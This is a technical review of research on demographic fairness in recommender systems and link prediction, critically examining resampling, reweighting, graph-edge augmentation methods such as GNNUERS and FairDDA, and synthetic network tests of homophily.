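In a study by Tsintzou and colleagues, women chose action films and romances about equally but received more action films as recommendations. Men chose few romances, with a bias of 0.58, and when the data included all 981 men, their recommendations contained even fewer (0.28). The researchers saw a "very similar picture" with equal numbers of women and men, and concluded that the imbalance in group size did not cause these differences.

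That conclusion goes a little too far. Action films made up about 49% of women's selections. They made up 57% of women's recommendations when the training data included all the men, and 54% when it included only 278 men. Using equal numbers of women and men removed about a third of the shift, although a single random sample of men can't show this reliably. The paper's simulations suggest why the rest remained.

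The simulations had 1,000 users in two groups and 1,000 items in two categories. When one group preferred the first category and the other, equally large group had no preference, the recommender gave both groups mostly items from that category. This happened even when the group with the preference made up only 5% of users.

This happens because the recommender adds up neighbours' choices. Suppose a woman's nearest neighbours are five men who choose action films 70% of the time and five women who choose each genre half the time. Together, 60% of their choices are action films. Her recommendation list contains only the films with the most support, so its share of action films can be even higher. Equal numbers of men and women don't remove the effect, because men's preferences are more one-sided.

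Group size mattered when the two groups had equally strong but opposite preferences. When each group chose 70% of its items from its favourite category, a group with 30% of the users or fewer was recommended less of that category than it had chosen. When the smaller group had 35% to 50% of the users, even that group was recommended more of its favourite category than it had chosen. Undersampling would therefore help a group with 30% of the users or fewer, but between 35% and 50% it could push a group's recommendations past its own preferences. When the groups were equal in size and each chose 80% of its items from its favourite category, the recommender suggested only that category to each group.

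### Profile size and popular tastes

Besides group size, how much people use a service and what they like may help explain differences in recommendation quality between groups. *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness* repeated and extended the work of Ekstrand and colleagues. It found that quality was lower for women than for men and declined steadily with users' age. Total usage and the popularity of what people consumed strongly predicted quality, and both varied between demographic groups. Part of the gap between men and women may therefore be due to differences in how much they use the service.

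Balancing the training data can't add ratings to a user's history. The model still has only eight ratings from someone who has rated eight films, however often training repeats the histories of similar people.

In *Investigating Potential Factors Associated with Gender Discrimination in Collaborative Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Dehpanah and colleagues (2020) studied profile size, the number of ratings per user, in the MovieLens 1M dataset. The 4,331 men in the training data had an average of 139 ratings each, and the 1,709 women had an average of 115.

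| Algorithm | Men | Women | Women's precision as a share of men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-based nearest neighbours | 0.235 | 0.162 | 69% |
| Item-based nearest neighbours | 0.242 | 0.175 | 72% |
| SVD++, embeddings | 0.133 | 0.095 | 71% |
| ListRankMF, embeddings trained for ranking | 0.160 | 0.118 | 74% |

They then sorted the users of each gender into 20 buckets by profile size. Precision rose with profile size for both genders. But with some algorithms, including user-based nearest neighbours, women still had lower precision than men with profiles of the same size, so profile size can't be the whole explanation either.

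But it also affects the results through the test itself, which hid a fifth of the ratings, or about 35 per man and 29 per woman. Because men have more hidden films, a random list would be more likely to contain them, and women's precision would be about 83% of men's. So a good part of the measured gap could exist even if the model predicted both groups' tastes equally well. Comparing people with equally long profiles largely removes this effect, which makes the remaining gap for user-based nearest neighbours more convincing than the averages in the table.

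Mansoury and colleagues tested two other explanations, one of which was how far a person's ratings depart from other people's. Women's ratings departed slightly more on average, but women received lower-quality recommendations than men with similarly unusual ratings.

The other was the entropy of a person's ratings, which measures how evenly they use the different scores. Its correlation with precision was about 0.9. However, the reported averages of 4.17 for men and 4.00 for women are impossible under the paper's formula, because five scores allow an entropy of at most 2.32 (with base-2 logarithms). If the program calculated entropy over the films someone had rated, instead of over the five scores, it would mostly have measured profile size again.

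The paper concludes that methods based on embeddings treat men and women more equally, SVD++ most of all. Its precision figures don't support this, because the ratio of women's precision to men's was about the same for all four algorithms. SVD++ did well on a different measure, miscalibration, which is how far recommendations differ from a user's existing tastes.

On Last.fm, the personalised algorithms served women worse than men, even though women's tastes were slightly more mainstream, as their better result with the most-popular list shows. People with mainstream tastes should be easier to serve, because the model has more data on what they like, so the popularity of people's tastes doesn't explain the gap in any simple way.

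*Analyzing Item Popularity Bias of Music Recommender Systems* (2021) tested seven algorithms on Last.fm data and found that most intensified popularity bias for women. A woman with slightly mainstream tastes may therefore be recommended much more mainstream music. Repeating women's histories in the training data could make this worse, because it also raises the play counts of tracks already popular among women.

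Under-18s make up about 8% of users in the Last.fm data and 4% in MovieLens 1M. Ungruh (2025) found that under-represented young users do not necessarily get worse recommendations, and that training tailored to them does not always help. *Beyond Parity* (2017) shows that a recommender can be unfair even when the recorded ratings accurately reflect what people like.

### Balancing examples for a language model

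Recommenders based on large language models offer another way to balance groups. In *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter*, Goksu, Yilmaz and Gunduz Oguducu (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, to read a list of films someone liked and recommend ten films. They restricted its output to titles in the MovieLens catalogue.

The training data came from 3,620 men and 1,375 women with at least 22 positive ratings each. The standard version had 20 examples per person, each pairing up to ten films from the person's history with up to ten later ones. The gender-balanced version kept everyone and had the same total of 99,900 examples, but half came from each gender, an average of 13.8 per man and 36.3 per woman. The extra examples for women were new excerpts from the same histories, not exact copies.

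A separate version balanced users under 35 with those 35 or over, using 17.6 examples per younger user and 23.2 per older user. The training prompts never mentioned gender or age.

In the test, the model received ten films from each user's history and had to recommend one hidden film, the last one the user had rated positively. The table shows the hit rate in per cent and the gaps in percentage points.

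| Training data | Hit rate | Gap between men and women | Gap between age groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.47 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Balanced by gender | 11.32 | 1.21 | not reported |
| Balanced by age | 12.39 | not reported | 0.38 |
| Standard, plus facts about films | 12.24 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

Gender balancing lowered the overall hit rate by more than a point and almost tripled the gap, while age balancing barely changed the hit rate and nearly halved the gap. The results may differ partly because age balancing was a much milder intervention, since the two age groups were closer in size.

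The changes in the gaps are weak evidence, though. With this many men and women, chance differences between test users alone give the gender gap a standard error of about one point, so neither 0.45 nor 1.21 is clearly different from zero. Neither of the age gaps is clearly different from zero either. Goksu and colleagues also trained each version only once. The drop in the overall hit rate after gender balancing, about 57 fewer users with a hit, is harder to dismiss, but it could also partly reflect an unlucky training run.

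The paper reports the gaps between men's and women's hit rates but not which group had the higher rate. The overall hit rates still limit the possible outcomes for women. At best, women had the lower rate before balancing and the higher rate afterwards. In that case, their hit rate would have risen from 12.14% to 12.20%, which is less than one additional woman with a hit, while men's fell from 12.6% to 11.0%. In every other case, women's hit rate fell too.

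There was probably little to correct. Everyone in this test supplied ten films and had one hidden film, so men's longer profiles gave them no advantage at that stage. The initial gap was less than 4% of the overall hit rate, whereas Mansoury and colleagues' tests on the same set of ratings found women's precision more than a quarter below men's. The models also differ, so this comparison only hints that profile size accounts for a large part of the usual gap.

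Goksu and colleagues also gave the model the same film history in two prompts, one with a male label and one with a female label, and measured how much the two recommendation lists overlapped on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap fell from 0.811 to 0.792 after gender balancing, so the label made slightly more difference. With age labels and age balancing, the overlap rose from 0.841 to 0.847.

The version in the last row of the table added 7,683 questions and answers about the films' genres and plots. It had smaller gaps for both attributes than the standard version, without using anyone's gender or age. These gaps are just as uncertain as the others, but adding information about films at least addresses a problem that repeating users can't. A change as small as writing titles as "Matrix, The" instead of "The Matrix" throughout the catalogue raised the hit rate by 1.8 points, more than gender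 balancing lowered it.

### Weighting the users a model serves badly

Melchiorre et al., Tsintzou et al. and Goksu et al. all balanced groups by resampling, but none compared resampling with group weights. *Consumer Fairness in Recommender Systems* criticises the field more generally for testing each correction only against models that ignore fairness, which makes it hard to tell which correction works best. The evidence above suggests that weights would avoid the data loss of undersampling but have the same basic limits as oversampling.

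Weights can also depend on users' tastes rather than their demographic groups. Li, Urbano and Hanjalic (2023), in *Mitigating Mainstream Bias in Recommendation*, identified users with unusual tastes by how useful the recommendations were to them, then gave errors for these users more weight in training. This improved their recommendations with little or no loss of overall accuracy.

This is the most encouraging result for reweighting users. Weighting by recommendation quality may have worked better because group weights give the same boost to a woman with excellent recommendations as to one with terrible ones, and they reduce the influence of every man, including those the model already serves badly. Quality-based weights give more influence to users who get poor recommendations, and they don't require data on anyone's gender or race.

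Li and colleagues did not study demographic groups, so the method's effect on a gender gap is unknown. It would depend on how many of the badly served users are women and on why the model serves them badly. If their profiles are simply short, there is little data to give more weight to. The method also depends on how accurately it measures recommendation quality. Li and colleagues warn that evaluations of individual users may be unreliable when there are too few interactions to test on, and light users have the fewest.

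### Repeating ratings of films by women

Resampling has worked much better for the people who make the items. In *Interplay between Upsampling and Regularization for Provider Fairness in Recommender Systems*, Boratto, Fenu and Marras (2020) studied film directors in MovieLens 10M, a larger set of ratings. Women directed 6.0% of the films, with a film by one woman and one man counting as half. These films had 3.9% of the interactions, and a standard recommender gave them 2.8% of the exposure in users' top ten recommendations.

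Boratto and colleagues repeated interactions with films directed by women until these made up 6.0% of the training data. This takes about 57 extra copies for every 100 original interactions with such films. They preferred films whose directors were mostly women, because repeating a rating of a film directed by both women and men also adds to the men's total. In another version, they added a penalty to the training loss that pushed women's share of the predicted scores towards 6.0%.

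| Version | Women's share of predicted scores | Women's share of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Standard recommender | 2.9% | 2.8% |
| Repeated interactions | 5.4% | 5.2% |
| Repeated interactions and penalty | 5.9% | 5.8% |

Repeating interactions alone closed three-quarters of the gap between women's exposure and their share of the catalogue, and adding the penalty closed most of the rest. Boratto and colleagues report that the combined method caused little or no loss in recommendation quality for users across the datasets they tested.

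The contrast with the music experiment makes sense because exposure depends much more directly on the number of interactions. A recommender tends to score films higher when they appear more often in its training data, so duplicating a rating moves the film up people's lists, but duplicating a woman's listening history doesn't lengthen the history that the model uses to choose tracks for her.

The result for film directors also concerns a different kind of fairness. Its target is a share of exposure, which a service can raise without predicting any user's preferences better, whereas consumer fairness requires more accurate predictions for particular people. The target is set to women's share of the catalogue, so the method would leave women at 6% of exposure even if the catalogue contained few of their films for unfair reasons.

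## Adding interactions for the worse-served group in recommender graphs

Another approach adds new edges between users in the worse-served group and items they haven't chosen. Unlike repeating existing interactions, this lengthens the users' histories, so the model has more to draw on when it scores items for them. Most of these methods work with GNN recommenders and search for the edges that most affect the gap in recommendation quality between groups.

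### How one edge changes a user's list

LightGCN, a simple GNN for user–item graphs, appears in most of these experiments. In each layer, a user's embedding becomes a weighted sum of the embeddings of the items linked to that user:

$$e_u^{(l+1)} = \sum_{i \in N(u)} \frac{e_i^{(l)}}{\sqrt{d_u\,d_i}}$$

Here $N(u)$ is the set of items linked to user *u*, and $d_u$ and $d_i$ are the numbers of edges at the user and the item. Each item's embedding is updated from its users in the same way. The final embedding is the average of the starting embedding and the outputs of all layers, of which there are usually three.

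The first layer adds information from the films a user has watched, the second from other people who watched those films, and the third from those people's films. For a user with four films, a fifth that is equally popular supplies a fifth of the first-layer sum, compared with about half a per cent when added for a user with 200.

A trained LightGCN can use a new edge without retraining, because it computes embeddings from whatever graph it receives. Tests usually count only the top ten items, so a small change in scores can move a relevant one onto or off the list. A few well-chosen edges can therefore shift a group's average recommendation quality, especially if its members have short interaction histories. *Robustness in Fairness against Edge-level Perturbations in GNN-based Recommendation* (Boratto, Fabbri and colleagues, 2024) found that a limited number of edge changes can also widen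 the gap between groups of users.

### GNNUERS: finding edges that contribute to a gap

Medda, Fabbri and colleagues (2023), in *GNNUERS*, wanted to explain such gaps. Their method looks for a small set of existing edges whose removal makes the two groups' recommendations equally good. For two groups, it minimises

$$L = \big(\text{NDCG}_1 - \text{NDCG}_2\big)^2 + \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{x}{1+x}$$

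where *x* measures how much of the graph has changed and β sets the weight of that penalty. NDCG depends on ranks, which jump from one whole number to the next, so training uses a smooth version. In it, a competing item adds almost 1 to an item's rank if it scores clearly higher and almost 0 if it scores clearly lower.

The penalty is meant to keep the set small, but it flattens quickly. The fraction *x*/(1 + *x*) is 0.990 when *x* is 100 and 0.9999 when *x* is 10,000, so the penalty does little to steer the search toward a hundred deletions rather than ten thousand.

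Training can't gradually adjust an edge that is either present or absent, so GNNUERS assigns each edge a real number, maps it to a value between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid, and rounds the result. It keeps the edges that round to 1 and deletes the rest. Methods like this normally calculate the loss from the rounded values and use it to update the unrounded ones. The numbers all start at 0, which becomes 0.5 after the sigmoid and 1 after rounding, so every edge is present at first. A deleted edge can't return, and the GNN's own weights stay fixed throughout.

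GNNUERS is unsuitable as a correction for two reasons. It uses the hidden test interactions, which no service would have in advance. It also updates the edge numbers using only the better-served group's results, so it searches for deletions that make that group's lists worse.

Medda and colleagues tested three GNNs (GCMC, LightGCN and NGCF) on data about films (MovieLens 1M), groceries (Ta Feng, 25,741 customers), music (a Last.fm sample of 268 listeners) and insurance products (346 customers). The table gives the percentage change in each group's NDCG after the deletions, with the better-served group first.

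| Data and groups | GCMC | LightGCN | NGCF |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens: younger, older | −21.6, −11.6 | −21.6, −15.4 | −11.6, −2.7 |
| MovieLens: men, women | −24.2, −14.6 | −22.8, −17.6 | −7.8, −1.8 |
| Ta Feng: older, younger | −78.9, −67.0 | −61.2, −51.3 | −28.1, −10.4 |
| Last.fm: older, younger | −40.4, −22.8 | −15.5, −5.9 | −9.6, −1.5 |
| Last.fm: women, men | −26.4, −12.0 | −16.7, −7.9 | −12.4, −0.9 |
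| Insurance: men, women | −20.0, −13.3 | −12.8, −5.2 | −9.6, −1.2 |

Both groups lost, but the better-served group always lost more, so the gaps narrowed. Medda and colleagues call the worse-served group's loss negligible, which is hard to reconcile with a 67% drop for younger grocery shoppers. A version that deletes only the better-served group's interactions caused smaller losses, and with NGCF on Last.fm it even raised men's NDCG by 2.5%.

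In some settings, deleting 1% of the edges was enough to narrow the gap, though on MovieLens that is still about 7,000 interactions. Random deletions did not reliably narrow the gap, so the choice of edges matters. No method consistently narrowed the gap between age groups in the insurance data.

The deleted edges differed between datasets, so they don't suggest one general cause. For gender on MovieLens, the search mostly removed interactions of men, especially men who had watched few films and had little in common with other men. For age in the grocery data, it concentrated on removing interactions of the most active older customers.

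### Adding edges instead of deleting them

The same five researchers turned this search into a correction in *Counterfactual Graph Augmentation for Consumer Unfairness Mitigation in Recommender Systems*. The loss has the same form, with β fixed at 0.5, but the search now adds edges, and only for users in the worse-served group. The search measures quality on validation data, a tenth of each user's interactions, separate from the training and test data. Each candidate edge's number starts at −5, which rounds to "absent".

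MovieLens has 1,709 women and 3,706 films, which makes about 6.3 million possible pairs. To narrow the search, the researchers tried five rules for choosing candidates:

- users whose top ten contained nothing relevant in the validation data
- the 35% of users with the fewest interactions
- the 35% who mostly choose unpopular items
- the 35% furthest in the graph from the better-served group
- the 20% of items that the worse-served group prefers most strongly.

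Combining a 35% rule for users with the rule for items leaves about 440,000 pairs.

*Fair Augmentation for Graph Collaborative Filtering* (Boratto, Fabbri and colleagues, 2024), a larger follow-up by the same team, describes the stopping rule. The search runs for at most 800 rounds and stops early if seven rounds in a row fail to reduce the gap by at least 0.0001. It then keeps the result from the round with the smallest gap. Because it records gaps only after adding some edges, this result can be worse than the original graph.

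The next table shows the results of the first test. Negative percentages mean the gap narrowed in the validation data. The last column gives the gap that remained in the test data with the best rule, in NDCG points on a 100-point scale.

| Data and attribute | Model | Gap change, all candidates | Gap change, best rule | Test gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, gender | GCMC | +14.5% | −53.8% | 2.2 |
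| | LightGCN | −100.0% | −100.0% | 1.4 |
| | NGCF | +6.9% | −100.0% | 1.7 |
| MovieLens, age | GCMC | +15.3% | −98.3% | 1.7 |
| | LightGCN | −74.1% | −92.6% | 1.2 |
| | NGCF | +10.0% | +5.5% | 2.3 |
| Last.fm, gender | GCMC | −93.7% | −99.7% | 2.4 |
| | LightGCN | +164.3% | −69.3% | 3.0 |
| | NGCF | −0.7% | −2.4% | 7.7 |
| Last.fm, age | GCMC | −89.9% | −97.3% | 3.9 |
| | LightGCN | +271.0% | −97.2% | 3.0 |
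| | NGCF | −32.6% | −49.9% | 6.2 |

The best rule nearly closed the gap in the validation data in seven of the twelve settings, but a gap of 1.2 to 3.9 points remained in the test data in all seven, so some of the apparent success came from overfitting the validation data. For age on MovieLens with NGCF, every rule widened the gap.

No rule worked in every setting. Choosing the items that older users most preferred widened GCMC's age gap on MovieLens by 544%. In ten of the twelve settings, choosing the users with the fewest interactions gave exactly the same figures as using no rule. Perhaps the search would have picked those users anyway, since adding one edge changes their embeddings most, or perhaps the program didn't apply the rule.

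The corrected models still compared well with older methods. On Last.fm, LightGCN with added edges had an NDCG of 40.9 and a gender gap of 3.0, compared with 41.1 and 10.6 for a nearest-neighbour recommender trained on resampled users. Since the underlying recommenders differ, the added edges may explain only part of the difference in gender gap.

### Who gained and who lost

The published results of the first test include overall NDCG and the gap, but not each group's NDCG, only a mention that the better-served group's quality barely changed. The 2024 follow-up, which covers nine GNNs and five datasets, provides a way to check that claim, because both groups' averages can be calculated from overall NDCG, the gap and the group sizes. The next table shows the results for MovieLens, assuming that men and younger users were better served, as they were in the first test.

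| Model | Men | Women | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGCN | 13.0 → 13.0 | 11.3 → 13.0 | 13.4 → 13.5 | 11.4 → 12.5 |
| SGL | 13.0 → 13.0 | 11.2 → 13.0 | 13.4 → 13.4 | 11.4 → 12.1 |
| HMLET | 12.6 → 12.7 | 11.1 → 12.5 | 13.1 → 13.0 | 11.1 → 12.1 |
| NCL | 12.9 → 12.9 | 11.0 → 11.6 | 13.4 → 13.3 | 11.0 → 12.2 |
| NGCF | 14.1 → 14.1 | 11.8 → 12.8 | 14.6 → 14.5 | 12.0 → 12.6 |
| XSimGCL | 12.5 → 12.5 | 10.8 → 11.3 | 12.9 → 12.9 | 10.9 → 10.9 |
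| AutoCF | 7.4 → 0.04 | 6.6 → 0.03 | 7.6 → 6.8 | 6.5 → 6.2 |
| SVD-GCN | 13.8 → 6.2 | 11.6 → 5.8 | 14.4 → 6.4 | 11.6 → 5.6 |

For the first six models, women's NDCG rose by up to 1.8 points while men's stayed the same, which is the result a correction should have. Repeating women's listening histories had never achieved this with a personalised algorithm.

By contrast, AutoCF and SVD-GCN failed. AutoCF's gender gap fell from 0.77 to 0.01 because almost nobody received a relevant film any more. The researchers reported the candidate rule with the smallest validation gap for each model, even if it ruined the recommendations. Requiring a minimum level of quality for each group would have excluded the AutoCF result. Boratto and colleagues suggest that SVD-GCN failed because its fixed weights suited the original graph's structure. The ninth model, DirectAU, barely changed because the search stopped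 after adding a few edges.

On a larger Last.fm sample of 4,546 listeners, the gap between men and women fell from 2.95 to 1.39 with LightGCN but did not improve with NGCF or SGL. Results were poor on the other three datasets. On Foursquare check-ins from New York, NGCF's overall NDCG rose from 7.9 to 8.4, but the gender gap grew from 0.24 to 1.30. On the Tokyo check-ins, SGL's overall NDCG also rose, but its gap grew from 0.15 to 1.38. Only one group received new edges, so the correction may have raised that group's results well above the other's. The worse-served group may also differ between the validation and test data because the initial gap was so small. On clothing rentals, the method had little effect on the models, which performed very poorly (NDCG of about 1 or less).

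On MovieLens, women's lists might also improve partly because the model gains access to more of their real behaviour. The search uses the validation interactions to decide which edges to add for women, whereas the uncorrected model uses them only to choose when to stop training. The validation set is a seventh the size of the training set, so this could matter. Adding women's validation interactions to the graph would be a useful control, but neither paper includes one.

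### Reusing the new edges with another model

If the added edges fill in something missing from the data, other recommenders should benefit from them too. Boratto and colleagues tested this by retraining seven other models on graphs that a GNN had augmented. Two were GNNs that don't use the graph when making recommendations, and five were not GNNs.

The gains did not carry over to other models. On MovieLens and the larger Last.fm sample, with gender as the attribute, the gap widened in 12 of 14 tests and stayed the same in one. It narrowed only for ENMF on Last.fm, where NDCG was just 1.0. On MovieLens, the edges selected using SGL cut SGL's own gap from 1.78 to 0.03, but when BPR, a standard embedding model, was trained on the same graph, its gap grew from 1.73 to 2.16 and its NDCG fell from 12.2 to 11.6.

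These tests change both the model and when it receives the new edges. The other models train on those edges, whereas the GNN that chose them receives them only after training. Retraining SGL on its own augmented graph would separate the two effects. Either way, a service that retrained or replaced its recommender would probably have to repeat the search.

### Invented interactions and people's tastes

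An added edge records a choice the person never made. The benefit's failure to carry over to other models suggests that such edges mostly compensate for one model's weaknesses and are weak evidence of what people want. Women's NDCG still rose, so false inputs can produce better lists, at least as judged by the films women later rated.

The number of added edges that match later choices is unknown, but these edges would be easy to count because the program in the first test already removes such matches from the validation and test data.

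Some rules for choosing candidates also risk stereotyping users. The item rule links women to films with an unusually high share of female viewers. Combined with the rule that selects users who received no relevant recommendations, it treats the women for whom the model performs worst as if they shared the tastes of women in general. A woman who dislikes those films could get worse recommendations even as the group's average improves. The papers report only averages, so this remains untested.

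Chen, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Recommendation Fairness via Data Augmentation*, build the assumption of shared tastes into their method, FDA. They assume that for every film a man clicked on or ignored, some woman would do the same with a similar film, and vice versa. FDA creates these similar films by making small, learned changes to real films' embeddings, rather than choosing them from the catalogue. It alternates between generating such examples and retraining the recommender on a mixture of real and invented data, with a limit on the invented share.

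This lowered accuracy. On MovieLens, NDCG for the top ten fell by 11% with BPR and by 7% with GCCF, a GNN. On Last.fm it fell by 2% and 4%. Chen and colleagues also applied FDA to a third model, NCF, but do not report its accuracy without the correction. One would expect some loss if men's and women's tastes really differ, although incomplete test data could exaggerate it.

One of their fairness measures takes the difference between the number of men and women shown each film, divides it by the total, and averages over films. With GCCF on MovieLens, FDA lowered this measure from 0.64 to 0.60. But the measure doesn't adjust for group size. Men make up 72% of these users, so it would be about 0.43 even if both genders were equally likely to be shown every film. Reaching zero would require showing each film to as many women as men, so women would have to be shown it at a much higher rate. None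 of their fairness measures compares the quality of the groups' recommendations.

Invented edges seem easiest to defend when they affect only the model they were made for and are not saved in people's histories. If saved, they could distort popularity counts, explanations such as "because you watched", and the training of the next model. This is a practical reason to add them only when the model makes recommendations, as in the experiments by Boratto and colleagues.

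### Pruning edges and masking features together

In *Improving Recommendation Fairness via Graph Structure and Representation Augmentation*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) object that invented interactions ignore real differences between groups. They also call their method, FairDDA, augmentation, but it removes edges, and they leave adding edges to future work.

FairDDA first trains two sets of embeddings, one to recommend accurately and one to predict each user's gender. A third, "debiased" set makes the final recommendations. For each interaction, the program calculates how far the item's score is above or below the user's average for items they have chosen, once with the accurate embeddings ($r^p$) and once with the debiased ones ($r^d$). It keeps the edge with probability

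$$p = \min\big(1,\ e^{\,r^d - r^p}\big)$$

If a film scores 0.1 above average with the accurate embeddings and 0.1 below average with the debiased ones, the edge stays with probability 0.82. Xu and colleagues call *p* the probability of pruning, but their formula keeps the edge when the random draw is 1. The idea is that if a film's score drops relative to the average once gender information is removed, some of its original score probably came from gender.

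The second part compares each number in the debiased embedding with the matching number in the gender embedding, and a small neural network turns the comparison into a mask. By the paper's formula, the mask multiplies each number by between 1.37 and 2. It can therefore shrink a suspicious feature by at most about a third relative to the others, and despite its name, it never removes one completely.

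FairDDA then adds three terms to the usual training loss. One requires the altered graph to reproduce the real interactions, and another keeps the altered and debiased embeddings similar. The third, the debiasing loss, penalises statistical dependence between the altered embeddings and the gender embeddings.

Xu and colleagues measure fairness by using the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the items recommended to men and women. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. They call this measure demographic parity. Their equal opportunity measure makes the same comparison but counts only correct recommendations. Boratto and colleagues instead try to close the gap in NDCG.

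The table shows the results for lists of ten, including versions of FairDDA without one of its parts. NDCG is on a 100-point scale.

| Method | MovieLens NDCG | MovieLens parity | MovieLens opportunity | Last.fm NDCG | Last.fm parity | Last.fm opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGCN | 20.2 | 0.292 | 0.361 | 19.7 | 0.286 | 0.351 |
| FDA | 18.7 | 0.264 | 0.344 | 17.0 | 0.229 | 0.302 |
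| FairCoRe | 21.4 | 0.123 | 0.198 | 19.9 | 0.122 | 0.232 |
| FairDDA | 21.4 | 0.118 | 0.183 | 20.0 | 0.102 | 0.212 |
| without debiasing loss | 21.6 | 0.246 | 0.302 | 20.7 | 0.224 | 0.294 |
| without edge pruning | 21.4 | 0.125 | 0.191 | 19.8 | 0.104 | 0.216 |
| without feature masking | 20.7 | 0.129 | 0.195 | 20.0 | 0.116 | 0.223 |

FairDDA had the smallest differences between groups on both datasets and slightly better accuracy than LightGCN. FairCoRe, which changes the embeddings rather than the data, came close. FDA's accuracy fell by about 14% here, compared with 2% to 4% in Chen and colleagues' own Last.fm test, though the two tests used different selections of users.

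Another test on MovieLens grouped users by 21 occupations instead of gender. LightGCN's reported parity and opportunity values are the same as in the gender test to four decimal places. Changing the groups should change both values, so the repeated values are probably a copying error. FairDDA's parity value was 0.213, compared with 0.246 for FairCoRe, and that comparison doesn't depend on the LightGCN values.

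Most of FairDDA's improvement comes from the debiasing loss. Without edge pruning, it still achieved 96% of the full method's reduction in the parity measure on MovieLens and 99% on Last.fm.

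## Testing the corrections on synthetic networks of known structure

Most tests of corrections for link prediction use the same few real networks, which differ in several ways at once. The political blogs network, for example, is far more homophilous than the Facebook friendship network, has half as many links per node, and has more equal groups. If a correction works on one and fails on the other, any of these differences could be the reason. In *Structural Bias Beyond Homophily*, Marey and colleagues tested whether corrections aimed at homophily still work when a network is unequal in other ways. They generated thousands of networks with chosen group sizes and levels of homophily, then ran three ordinary methods and six corrections on them.

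Homophily probably does not describe a network fully. *Multiscale mixing patterns in networks* (2017) shows five networks of 40 nodes and 160 edges that all have an assortativity of zero but very different local patterns. If some people link only within their group and others only outside it, the average can be the same as if everyone mixed at random.

### Growing a network with chosen group sizes and homophily

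The generator extends the Barabási–Albert model, in which nodes join one at a time and prefer to link to nodes that already have many links. This preferential attachment produces a few hubs with far more links than anyone else. One setting, α, fixes the share of nodes in each of two groups. Another, β, controls homophily. A newcomer links to an existing node *v* with probability proportional to

$$\deg(v) + \mathbb{1}[\text{same group}]\,(e^{\beta}-1)$$

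With β = 0, group membership has no effect. With β = 2, the bonus for belonging to the newcomer's group is about 6.4. Someone with three links is about three times as attractive to a newcomer from their own group as to one from the other group (9.4 against 3). For someone with 60 links, the bonus raises attractiveness by only about a tenth, so hubs attract newcomers from both groups.

In the political blogs setting, newcomers choose all their links by this rule. In the friendship and co-authorship settings, they use it only to choose a first contact, the "anchor", and then link mostly or entirely to the anchor's contacts. The number of links each newcomer makes also varies. For blogs it averages 14 with a standard deviation of about 50, so most newcomers make very few links and a small number make more than a hundred.

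Marey and colleagues tuned the remaining settings until the synthetic networks resembled three real ones. The co-authorship network comes from HAL, a French research archive, with gender inferred from first names.

| Network and attribute | Nodes | Assortativity, real | Assortativity, synthetic | Links per node, real | Links per node, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political blogs, leaning | 1,222 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 27.4 | 28.6 |
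| Facebook friendships, gender | 1,034 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 52 | 33 |
| Co-authors, gender | 860 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 6.1 | 6.5 |

According to the paper, the synthetic networks reproduce the number of links well in all three settings, but the synthetic friendship network has over a third fewer links than the real one. The researchers then varied α and β over a 32 × 32 grid with everything else fixed, which gave 1,024 networks per setting for each random seed.

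### Measuring how a network is unequal

For each network, the researchers computed 14 structural measures. Assortativity, from Newman, in *Mixing patterns in networks*, compares the share of same-group edges, *s*, with the share $s_0$ expected if people linked at random but each group kept its total number of links:

$$r = \frac{s - s_0}{1 - s_0}$$

If 80% of edges are same-group and the two groups have equally many links, $s_0$ is 0.5 and *r* is 0.6. If one group has 80% of the links, $s_0$ is 0.68 and *r* is only 0.375. (The formula printed in the appendix of *Structural Bias Beyond Homophily* would divide by zero. The value for the political blogs matches the one Laclau and colleagues found, so the program probably used the correct version.)

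Three other measures feature most in the results:

- Neighbourhood diversity, which the paper calls heterogeneity, is 1 for a person whose contacts are split evenly between the groups and 0 for a person whose contacts all belong to one group. The person with eight same-group and two cross-group neighbours scores 0.4. The network's score is the difference between the two groups' averages, divided by the overall average.
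- Hub concentration compares how steeply the number of people falls off as the number of links rises in each group. A slower fall means that the group has more hubs. The measure is the ratio of the two groups' exponents, so 1 means equality.
- Information flow uses a criterion by Jalali and colleagues, which *Information Access Equality on Network Generative Models* (2021) describes as whether information flows equally among all groups. It estimates how easily a random walk carries information between two people, then takes the largest difference between the distributions for any two pair types.

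The remaining measures cover centrality, distances between groups and effective resistance. One of the resistance measures, which *Structural Group Unfairness* (2023) calls control, is the sum of the resistances between a person and each of their direct contacts. It is high for people whose links have no alternative route. In the earlier line of four people with a woman at each end, each woman's control is 1 and each man's is 2. Linking the two women turns the line into a ring, and everyone's control becomes 1.5.

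### Homophily explains most of the variation

The ordinary methods were node2vec, a graph convolutional network, and singular value decomposition (SVD), which compresses the table of who links to whom into embeddings. Each method suggested ten new contacts per person. Marey and colleagues then trained random forests to predict each method's demographic parity and equal opportunity gaps from the 14 measures. R² is the share of the variation in a gap that these predictions account for. The last two columns give the R² from assortativity alone as a percentage of the R² from all 14 measures.

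| Setting | R², parity gap | R², opportunity gap | Assortativity alone, parity | Assortativity alone, opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political blogs | 0.99–1.00 | 0.91–0.93 | 93–97% | 89–95% |
| Friendships | 0.99 | 0.97 | 81–89% | 95–97% |
| Co-authors | 0.99–1.00 | 0.93–0.96 | 83–95% | 97% |

This result is awkward for a paper about bias beyond homophily. Even in the weakest case, SVD on the friendship networks, assortativity alone predicted about 80% of the variation in the parity gap. Marey and colleagues acknowledge that assortativity plays a "central but not exclusive role". This evidence supports starting with homophily, as Fairwalk and FairDrop did.

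These percentages are specific to this collection of networks, however, and would change with another grid. The researchers raised β from zero to the point where assortativity stopped rising. This wide range favored homophily, whose share would probably have been smaller if they had also varied the number of links or the strength of the hubs. The near-perfect R² for parity is also unsurprising, because only two settings varied and both can be inferred from the 14 measures together. In describing the regressions, the paper doesn't mention testing on networks left out of training, and without such a test a random forest's R² tends to be too high.

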